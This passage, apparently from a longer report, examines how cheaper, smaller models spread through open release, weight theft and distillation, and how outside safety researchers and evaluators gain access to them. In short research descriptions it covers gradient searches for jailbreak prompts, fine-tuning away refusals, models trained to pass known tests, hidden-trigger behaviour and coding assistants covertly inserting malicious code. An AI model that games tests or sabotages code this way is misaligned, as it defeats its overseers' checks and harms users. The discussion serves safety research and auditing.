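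The counts also rest on the assumption that any copy can do the work if it has enough tokens. Epoch AI limited its estimate to tasks that AI could already perform, and warned that people can do many things that models can't do with any amount of computing power. In November 2026, Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's work, and none met the standard it sets for employees. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two highest-ranked models on its capabilities index. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam (2026) doubts that running huge numbers of agents in parallel will make AI dramatically more capable.

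## Cheaper to build, run and copy: the spread and theft of models

The estimates so far of how many copies could run mostly assume that the company that trained a model also runs it. Other people can get the same abilities by training an equivalent model, downloading published weights, or stealing private ones. Training takes a large budget, experienced engineers and many chips, while someone who already has the weights needs only enough chips to run them. Smaller models make all three routes easier, though to different degrees.

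### The price of another GPT-3

In *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a series of posts published by the research organization Rethink Priorities in December 2022, Ben Cottier studied GPT-3 and eight similar models to investigate how models spread. DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, seven months after OpenAI published GPT-3. But 23 months passed before anyone deliberately reproduced GPT-3 and shared the result. Meta did so with OPT-175B, giving the weights to researchers who applied.

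Cottier was 85 percent confident that nobody had publicly built such a model in those two years except companies with more than $10 million and a machine-learning research program, sometimes working with universities or governments. The main obstacle was the cost of computing, followed by a shortage of people who knew how to train large models. Training text was cheap by comparison, and most of the ideas were already public.

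The cost of computing fell quickly. Cottier estimated that GPT-3's final training run cost $12 million, while OPT-175B's cost only $1.7 million, largely because Meta had newer chips. Including failed runs and preliminary experiments, the estimated totals were about $49 million and $6 million.

DeepMind's rule offered a further saving. From the 2022 loss formula, Cottier calculated that a developer could match GPT-3 with about a third of the training compute. This was the formula in which Besiroglu and colleagues later found mistakes, and their corrected version gives a smaller saving:

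| | GPT-3 | Equivalent, 2022 formula | Equivalent, corrected formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 175 billion | 15 billion | 41 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.2 trillion | 780 billion |
| Training compute | 3.1 × 10²³ | 1.05 × 10²³ | 1.9 × 10²³ |
| Weights at 16 bits | 350 GB | 30 GB | 82 GB |
| 80 GB chips needed, with 20% overhead | 6 | 1 | 2 |

The training compute falls by a factor of 1.6 instead of three. Cottier had guessed that a threefold cut would let about ten times as many developers afford a GPT-3 equivalent, since small budgets are much more common than large ones. By the same reasoning, a 1.6-fold cut would let fewer than three times as many afford one. Newer chips therefore probably did more than the new scaling law to make GPT-3 affordable.

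A smaller model is easier to train because engineers don't have to divide it among so many chips. EleutherAI tried to reproduce GPT-3 but got only as far as a model with 20 billion parameters, which was significantly worse. According to the corrected formula, a model of that size could have matched GPT-3's loss if EleutherAI had trained it on about 2 trillion tokens. That would still have taken less compute than OpenAI used for GPT-3.

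Over-training makes a small model more expensive to build from scratch, because a newcomer who trains a model like Llama 3 8B has to pay for the same extra compute that Meta did. Anyone who downloads Llama 3 gets the benefit of that compute for free.

### Why training is the harder step

Cottier used BLOOM, an open-weight model about the size of GPT-3, to find out what it costs to run a model. Running one instance for 24 hours cost about $240 and produced 150 million English words. That is as many words as 270 people would produce by thinking nonstop for a day at 380 words per minute. Buying the same amount of text from OpenAI would have cost about $4,000.

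Cottier also estimated the cost of much larger projects:

| Project | Computing | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| Write as much as 1% of Twitter's users do, for a year | $160,000 | $250,000 |
| Help a million programmers work slightly faster | $2 million | $500,000 |
| The largest deployment that seemed worthwhile | $2.6 million | Not estimated |

The last of these came to about 20 percent of the cost of developing the model, with a 90 percent interval from 10 to 68 percent. Far more people could afford to run such a model than to build one, so Cottier concluded that anyone who wants to limit the spread of dangerous models should focus on development.

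In February 2023, Cottier changed his mind about the 20 percent after new evidence persuaded him that the most successful commercial models use much more compute in deployment than in development. He kept the conclusion, though, because a developer must pay for most of the training before having anything to use, while deployment can start small. Someone with a thousandth of the budget for a large deployment can still run a thousandth as many copies, but the same fraction of GPT-3's training budget isn't enough to train it.

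I think this is the better argument, but it applies only until somebody publishes the weights.

After Meta and the group behind BLOOM shared their GPT-3-like models, Cottier estimated that hundreds to thousands of people had the skills and resources to run one on their own.

### Followers catch up while leaders move ahead

Falling costs also help the companies that are already ahead. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects of better chips and algorithms. The access effect is that a given level of performance gets cheaper, so more developers can reach it. For example, training a program to classify images with 93 percent accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that a given budget, including the largest, buys a better model.

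If a dangerous ability appears once a model is good enough, the company with the most money gets there first. As costs fall, medium-sized companies and eventually individuals reach the same level, but by then the richest company has a much better model. DeepMind's scaling result had both effects, letting other developers match Gopher with about half the compute and letting DeepMind build a better model, Chinchilla, for about the price of Gopher.

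How long the head start lasts depends on the difference in budgets and on how fast costs fall. Pilz and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power a dollar buys doubles about every two years. If algorithms also improve threefold a year, the rate in Astral Codex Ten's retrospective on Bio Anchors, the cost of training a model of given quality falls about 4.2-fold per year. At that rate, a developer with a tenth of the leader's budget reaches the same level 1.6 years later, and one with a hundredth reaches it 3.2 years later.

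Leaders can extend this head start by spending more each year and keeping their best methods secret. But their advantage shrinks on tasks where better performance stops being useful. Programs have read handwritten digits almost perfectly since the early 2000s, so even the richest company has little left to gain there. The same could be true of some kinds of misuse, since a criminal whose scam already works doesn't need the best model.

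Pilz and colleagues suggest that leading companies use their head start to prepare defenses, for instance by finding flaws in software before weaker models can exploit them. They warn that this may not work in biotechnology, where attack could be much easier than defense. So it matters how long the head start lasts, and published or stolen weights can end it immediately.

### How far behind are open weights?

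Cottier's 23 months is one measure of the delay between a leading model and an equally good one with available weights. The true delay was longer, because Cottier later accepted that OPT-175B was very likely much worse than GPT-3. For GPT-4, the delay was at most 21 months, since Llama 3.3 70B had overtaken it by December 2024.

There is a further delay before an equally good model runs on hardware that many people own. Kimi K2.6 is free to download, but few people have the eight 80 GB chips it needs.

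Puri (2026), in *Small models, big threats*, used test results for more than 5,000 open models to measure how quickly models are shrinking. The size needed for an average score of 35 percent on six tests fell about tenfold in a year. This is much faster than the estimate Li cited, that a 2026 model matches a 2023 model ten times its size. Puri's rate is for a fairly modest score, and Puri warns that developers may have tuned their models to the tests. Another reason for caution is that small models have improved much more in reasoning than in knowledge, according to Li's work on obscure facts.

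Puri, a researcher at RAND, also estimated how much computing power it would take to repeat past disinformation, fraud and voice-cloning campaigns with models under 30 billion parameters. Ten V100s, which are older Nvidia chips, would be more than enough for any of the campaigns studied and would cost thousands of dollars secondhand. Many of the campaigns could be run on a single high-end Apple computer.

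These estimates show that the computing is affordable, but not that the campaigns would succeed. Puri acknowledges that nobody has fully shown that models this small are good enough. In Cottier's Twitter example, staff cost more than chips, so computing power was not the main expense even with larger models.

Smaller models may matter more because they let people avoid supervision. OpenAI can close the account of someone who uses its models for cyberattacks, but it can't stop that person from running a model on their own computer. Restricting the hardware would also be difficult. Puri found that ordinary uses such as transcribing customer calls and predicting protein structures needed more computing power than the harmful campaigns, so a limit low enough to stop the campaigns would stop those uses too.

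### The Llama leak and the security of weights

Cottier left theft out of his case studies because leaks and espionage did not seem to have mattered so far, though he recognized that thieves try to avoid notice. Three months later, in March 2023, the weights of Meta's first Llama models leaked online. Meta had meant them only for approved researchers. The largest model had 65 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, almost the same as Chinchilla, whose weights DeepMind had kept private. The smallest, with 7 billion parameters, needs 3.5 GB at 4 bits per parameter and can run on a laptop.

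RAND (2024) counted at least one, and arguably two, irreversible leaks of leading models. It cited press reports about Llama and a model from the French company Mistral. The Llama leak is weak evidence of how hard it is to steal a closely guarded model, because Meta had already given the weights to many outsiders.

RAND interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government for its report on protecting model weights. It focused on weights because they contain the result of all the computing, data and research that went into a model. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million. Someone who stole its weights could run it with only chips and the model's basic design, which is harder to keep secret than the weights.

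RAND expected the best models to take up terabytes, and thought this would make unauthorized copying easier to notice or prevent. The table compares how long files of different sizes take to copy over a connection of one gigabit per second, and how many chips it takes to hold each model:

| Model | Weights | Copying time | 80 GB chips needed, with 20% overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B, 4 bits | 3.5 GB | 28 seconds | 1 |
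| Chinchilla, 16 bits | 140 GB | 19 minutes | 3 |
| Gopher, 16 bits | 560 GB | 75 minutes | 9 |
| Kimi K3, 4 bits | 1,400 GB | 3 hours | 21 |

Even the largest file takes only a few hours to transfer, so size alone is not much protection. A larger file is harder to steal if the owner monitors and limits large transfers, but an owner who does that well can protect a 140 GB file too. Shrinking a model from Gopher's size to Chinchilla's therefore affects the risk of theft less than replacing poor security with good security does.

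Models are hard to secure against a government. RAND defines five levels of security for five classes of attacker, the most capable being well-funded state operations, and notes that even American intelligence agencies have suffered severe breaches. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of the most advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public, so the short list of known leaks is weak evidence that theft is rare.

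Most cases made public since then involve something other than weights. According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), the Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer in 2024 for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies. ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’* notes that Anthropic was investigating a claim of unauthorized access to its Mythos model in April 2026. Unauthorized use differs from having a copy of the model, because the owner can cut off access.

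### What a thief can do without a data center

A thief with a limited number of chips can run more copies of a smaller model. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI could support 7 million digital workers on the equivalent of about 480,000 H100s. At the same efficiency, a thief with 1,000 H100s could run about 15,000. If the stolen model took a quarter as much compute per token, the thief could run about 60,000.

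This is a lot of workers for a criminal group, but a tiny fraction of what the owner can run. A government or a large company with its own data centers could come much closer. A criminal group couldn't close the gap by stealing chips. Rogelberg (2026), in *Thieves stole an Nvidia-branded truck filled with just 20,000 pounds of sand*, describes stolen AI hardware as a $150 million problem for the technology industry. Anthropic spent more than 60 times that amount on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

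Models that reason at length make chips even more important. Ord considers a scenario in which training compute stops growing while the compute used for each task rises 100-fold. A thief avoids the cost of training but still has to pay for every answer. If a model costs $100 million to train and a rival company expects to spend $10 million running it, stealing the weights would save the company 91 percent of the total. If the running cost rises 100-fold to $1 billion, theft saves only 9 percent.

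Ord concludes that stolen weights would become somewhat less valuable. Published weights would also be less useful to honest users and less dangerous when misused, because everyone would have to pay for the long reasoning. This seems right for a company that wants to serve millions of customers. It is less convincing for a thief who could not have trained the model at any price, because the weights give the thief something that money alone could not buy.

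High running costs also offer little protection against someone who needs only a few answers. If each answer costs $100 instead of $1, ten of them still cost only $1,000. Some of the most harmful uses are of this kind. Ord's example is a person looking for information that would help them acquire chemical or biological weapons. Long reasoning could even increase this risk, because it lets weaker models reach the necessary level, so the weights of more models could be dangerous.

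### Copying a model through its answers

A company can also copy some of a model's abilities without getting its weights, by collecting the model's answers and training its own model on them. Developers use the same method, called distillation, to shrink their own models, but distilling a competitor's model usually breaks the competitor's terms of use.

American companies and officials have accused Chinese developers of distilling American models on a large scale. In February 2026, Google reported campaigns that used more than 100,000 prompts to try to replicate the reasoning of its Gemini models, according to Fox News. In April, the White House accused foreign groups, mainly in China, of "industrial-scale" distillation. The Chinese embassy called the accusation "pure slander," PC Gamer reported.

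The US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI went further in September in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and said these companies had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. The agencies described distillation as the core of the companies' development strategy and said it greatly shortened development and reduced the cost of training.

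Billions of tokens is a small amount for pre-training. Ten billion is less than a thousandth of the 15 trillion Meta used to train Llama 3, and would cost $100,000 at the $10 per million that OpenAI charged for GPT-4o's output. A company that distills another's model still has to train its own on trillions of tokens from elsewhere. The copied answers are probably most useful in the later stages of training, where a small number of good examples can teach a model to reason or use a computer.

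So distillation can save a developer a lot of research without saving most of the computing. It also gives the developer less than theft would, because the new model learns only from the answers the developer collected, while stolen weights contain everything the original model learned. In a statement quoted by Just Security, Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, called distillation "part of the reason" for China's rapid progress. His account is more plausible than the agencies' stronger description, since several of these companies have also trained very large models of their own.

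Distillation can also speed up the release of open weights. According to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*, federal agencies allege that Moonshot AI used 18 American models, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, to train Kimi K2 and Kimi K3. Moonshot AI published Kimi K3's weights in late July 2026. If the allegation is true, anyone with enough chips can now run a model trained partly on the outputs of models whose owners never released the weights.

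Better protection of weights doesn't prevent this, because the companies sell the answers. They can look for suspicious customers and block them, but Toner (2026) testified to the US Senate that companies have to balance preventing misuse against keeping their products easy to use. Smaller models make this balance harder because their answers are cheaper, which attracts more customers and lowers the cost of buying a large collection of answers.

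## Access for safety researchers outside the laboratories

Safety researchers can use a model's weights to look inside it, though criminals can use the same weights to avoid supervision. DeepMind's 2022 result raised the hope that a university group with a few chips could run, fine-tune and inspect a smaller model that matched the largest ones.

GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, Chinchilla had 70 billion, and one of Meta's first Llama models had 13 billion. The table shows how many 80 GB chips each size needs, first to run at 16 bits and then to fine-tune every parameter, using EleutherAI's minimum of 16 bytes per parameter:

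| Parameters | Weights at 16 bits | Chips to run, with 20% overhead | Memory to fine-tune | Chips to fine-tune |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 175 billion | 350 GB | 6 | 2,800 GB | 35 |
| 70 billion | 140 GB | 3 | 1,120 GB | 14 |
| 13 billion | 26 GB | 1 | 208 GB | 3 |

A server usually holds eight such chips. A group with one server could run a model of any of these sizes, but could fully fine-tune only the smallest. Researchers can avoid most of the hardware demands of full fine-tuning by freezing the original parameters and training a small number of new ones. Groups without a server could rent one, and Cottier estimated that running BLOOM would cost only about $240 a day.

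In February 2023, Meta reported that its 13-billion-parameter Llama beat GPT-3 on most tests. Outside researchers could now run a model with GPT-3's level of ability on one chip instead of six. DeepMind's rule explains only part of this improvement. By the corrected loss formula, a model of that size would need nearly 6 trillion training tokens to match GPT-3, but Meta used 1 trillion, so better text and training methods probably made up much of the difference. A month later, researchers at Stanford fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama to follow instructions. The fine-tuning took three hours on eight 80 GB chips and cost less than $100 in computing.

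### Questions, fine-tuning and full weights

Chips are only part of the problem, because a model's owner decides what outsiders may do with it. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish several kinds of access:

- Black-box access lets a researcher send the model questions and read its answers, as any customer can.
- Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities of possible next tokens.
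- White-box access gives the researcher the weights, and with them every intermediate result and the ability to fine-tune.
- "Outside-the-box" access covers the developer's records, including training data, source code and the results of internal tests.

Different safety work needs different access:

| Safety work | Least access that allows it |
|---|---|
| Running test questions, writing attacks by hand | Questions and answers |
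| Searching for attacks using token probabilities | Questions, answers and probabilities |
| Searching for attacks using gradients, studying internal workings, fine-tuning | Permission to run any computation on the model |
| Checking training data, methods and source code | The developer's records |

Gradients are one reason the third row is so useful. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether any prompt can get a model to explain how to make a weapon. A researcher who can only ask the model questions and read its answers has to guess at prompts. With the weights, an algorithm can calculate how small changes to the prompt would affect the probability of the forbidden answer, and keep making the changes that raise it most. If this search fails, that is much better evidence of safety than a few hundred failed guesses.

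A model that refuses a request may still be able to fulfill it. Researchers can test this by fine-tuning the model, since a little extra training can remove the refusal and reveal the ability. Some companies let customers fine-tune a model through an interface without seeing its weights, which is enough for some of this work. But these companies can reject training examples, including those a safety researcher may need.

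Casper and colleagues also argue that a model's answers alone can mislead testers. A commercial product may combine a model with filters that block certain questions and answers, and a black-box tester can't tell whether the model or a filter stopped an attack. A developer who knows the test questions can train the model to pass the test without fixing the underlying problem.

When lobbying the European Union in 2021, Google argued that there would always be better ways to check an AI system than looking at its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this unsubstantiated. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) makes a more careful case for such "black-box" tests, arguing that they provide concrete evidence about the system people use, work the same way on any design, and carry less risk of leaks than stronger kinds of access. The paper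 treats black-box access as the minimum for a useful audit and examines when auditors need more.

Laboratories that fear leaks can still allow deeper study. According to Casper and colleagues, a researcher can do everything in the table's first three rows without holding a copy of the weights, if the owner runs the researcher's computations and returns the results. They call this "de facto white-box" access. In 2023, Bucknall and Trager made a related proposal for "structured access", meaning interfaces through which researchers can see more of a model than ordinary customers can.

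### Chinchilla stayed private

A university group with three A100s could have run Chinchilla in 2022, but DeepMind never released the weights. The best-known study of the model's internal workings, *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023), came from DeepMind's own researchers.

The large models that outsiders could examine in 2022 came from other developers and included OPT-175B, BLOOM and Tsinghua University's GLM-130B. All three followed the older practice of training on relatively little data, only about one to three tokens per parameter. They therefore needed more memory than a smaller model of the same quality trained on more data. Tsinghua's team reduced the memory GLM-130B needed by storing its parameters at 4 bits each, which let it run on four gaming graphics cards.

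From 2023, researchers had much better small models to work with. EleutherAI made Pythia, a set of 16 models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, for research. It trained them on public text in a known order and saved 154 versions of each during training, so anyone could trace when a model learned something and which text it had just been trained on. Pythia gives researchers outside-the-box access (to training data and methods) as well as white-box access (to the weights), and few commercial developers offer both. Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma models were more capable, but the companies published the weights without the training data.

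OpenAI released two gpt-oss models in August 2025, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. The larger has about 117 billion parameters, most of them stored at roughly 4 bits, and fits on one 80 GB chip, so a university could buy the hardware needed to inspect it. GPT-3, released five years earlier, needed six chips, and researchers outside OpenAI could not inspect it because its weights were private.

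Many researchers did not use the better models. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) examined 184 papers on the internal workings of language models. Of those published since February 2023, 60.6 percent studied models that scored below 40 percent on the MMLU benchmark, where Chinchilla scored 67.6 percent. Only a small number studied models that scored 70 percent or more, although such models were available for download.

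Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues suspect that engineering is part of the reason researchers study small models. Laboratories with 80 GB chips can study models of up to about 70 billion parameters, but they have to split larger models across several machines and adapt their experiments. The survey can't show how much engineering contributes. Researchers may also prefer small models because experiments finish sooner, or to compare their results with earlier papers on the same model.

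The problem has become worse for the largest models. Kimi K3 needs at least 21 chips even at 4-bit precision, and one person's experiments would leave most of them idle.

### Sharing one copy of a large model

Researchers can share the hardware. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues built the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a public service that keeps large open models loaded and lets many people experiment on them at once. An experiment works like this:

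1. The researcher writes a short program on an ordinary computer, specifying which of the model's internal values to read or change.
2. Software called NNsight converts the program into a list of operations and sends it to NDIF.
3. NDIF's server carries out these operations in the middle of the model's own calculation.
4. The server sends back only the values the researcher asked to keep.

In one example, a researcher gives Llama 3.1 8B the words "The truth is the" and sets three values in one of its layers to 10. The model continues with "lie" instead of "truth". The researcher can run the same kind of program on a model 50 times as large without owning the chips it runs on.

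NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* lists Llama 3.1 405B among the models researchers can use. At 16 bits per parameter, that model needs 13 chips with 80 GB each. An experiment may take less than a second, so a group that bought its own chips would leave them idle most of the time. According to NDIF's *The Fabric*, the service is free and runs on part of a cluster at the University of Illinois. Users need a US affiliation or collaborator, though anyone can run NNsight on their own hardware.

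Other public facilities serve broader groups of scientists. *New AI Inference Service Now Ready for Science at Argonne* (Woodie, 2026) describes a service that gives scientists linked to the US Energy Department's laboratories access to dozens of open models, including Llama, Gemma and gpt-oss. The National Science Foundation supports NDIF and also runs a pilot program that lends computing to researchers. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* reports that one team tested whether someone could manipulate AI coding assistants into inserting hidden malicious code while appearing to work normally, and found that this was a real security risk.

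These facilities solve the shortage of chips, but they host only models whose weights are public. A company could offer a similar service for a private model, since users wouldn't need to download the weights. The company would have to stop users from extracting the weights piece by piece, and the service would still reveal much about the model's design. So far, companies have mostly chosen to give access to a few trusted evaluators instead.

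### Do results from small models carry over?

Researchers who can't study the best models can study smaller ones and hope that the results apply to larger ones. The Pythia models make this easy to test because they differ mainly in size. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) looked at how Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters carry out simple tasks. The components that performed a task could change during training, but the overall method stayed much the same and was similar in models of different sizes. This is encouraging, though frontier models are much larger than any of the models in the study.

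*Position* (2025) argues that the law should require leading companies to release small "analog" versions of their models. It relies heavily on an experiment by Oozeer and colleagues with steering vectors, which are lists of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal values to make a behavior more or less likely. Oozeer and colleagues found vectors in models with 0.5 to 1 billion parameters and translated them for use in larger ones. In one case, the translated vector cut an unwanted behavior from 100 percent of the time to less than 5 percent, within two percentage points of the result from a vector made for the larger model. The method worked for seven kinds of behavior, including refusing requests, flattering the user and acting on a hidden trigger.

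If fixes transfer from small models to frontier models, a university could develop a fix on a small model using one chip, and a company could apply it to a model hundreds of times larger. But translating the fix between the two models requires access to the internal values of both. An outsider could propose a fix for a private model but couldn't check that it worked. The small model would help most if the company trained it in the same way as the large one, and outsiders would have to trust the company about that too.

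The DeepMind study of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, gives more mixed evidence. The researchers studied how the model produces the right letter in a multiple-choice question once it has identified the right answer. Methods developed on much smaller models worked without major changes, and the researchers found a small set of components that produced the letter. Some of these seemed to represent an answer's position in the list, such as second or third. However, when the researchers replaced A, B, C and D with random labels, this explanation accounted for only part of what the components did.

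Some abilities don't exist in small models. According to *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, models in the GPT-3, Gopher and Chinchilla families with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing on MMLU, while those with 70 to 280 billion did far better. So a researcher in 2022 with only a small model could not have studied how models answer such questions. Casper and colleagues cite work by Schaeffer and colleagues on how the choice of test can mislead people about these jumps in ability, so some of them may be less sudden than they look.

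Small models have improved so much that a researcher with one chip can now study many things that once required a large model. But the abilities that most worry people, such as hacking and carrying out long research projects, tend to appear first in the newest private models and may not appear in small open models until much later.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In April 2026, Anthropic limited its Claude Mythos Preview model to selected organizations that would use it to secure software, because the model was so good at hacking. Researchers outside those organizations could not ask it questions. Ord had hoped that safety researchers could study powerful systems while they were still too expensive for wide use, but researchers can do this only if the owner gives them access.

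Government testers don't always get access to models either. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported in September that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute. In December, the British government told Parliament that its AI Security Institute had a strong relationship with Anthropic and continued to test the world's most capable models before release (UK Parliament, *USA*, 2026). Both reports can be true, because the government didn't claim that the institute tests every model.

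METR has had more access to Anthropic than most outsiders, and that access has grown. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared an unredacted draft of its risk assessment. A year later, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) still relied entirely on a report written by Anthropic. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it, though it removed nothing.

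In October 2026, Anthropic announced a closer arrangement, promising a METR team "employee-like access" in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people received company equipment and workspace. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early talks with Hugging Face, which hosts open models. Anthropic's evaluators are not allowed to hold shares in it. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, cautioned that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

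The most revealing result so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which assesses how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. According to METR, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the evidence included information about training that companies rarely share: the compute used in each area, test scores for internal models, forecasts for a future model and interviews with staff. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025.

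Internal data can change conclusions about the pace of AI progress. The scores of unreleased models make it hard to maintain that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and then continued at its old rate, though Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at released models could still argue this. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's public risk report in August put the acceleration of its research at less than a factor of two, while the private version added that the factor might plausibly be higher. METR calculated from the private version's figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but thought Anthropic might already have crossed its own early-warning threshold.

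Readers can't check most of this because Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR kept the right to disclose when a removal mattered to its conclusions, and it listed the kinds of evidence it could not discuss. According to Brinsa, METR worked from records and interviews and didn't ask to try the unreleased models itself. Casper and colleagues call this outside-the-box access. A smaller model would not have made it easier to get, because METR needed Anthropic's records, which more chips could not replace.

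Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic in November for METR's full report. Anthropic refused on December 4. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026), who heads the company's British and Irish business, accepted that removing material from the report makes it hard for others to verify METR's work, and called this a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess. Byrne (2026) replied the same day, arguing that the committee could read the report in confidence without helping any competitor, and asked for a copy by December 11.
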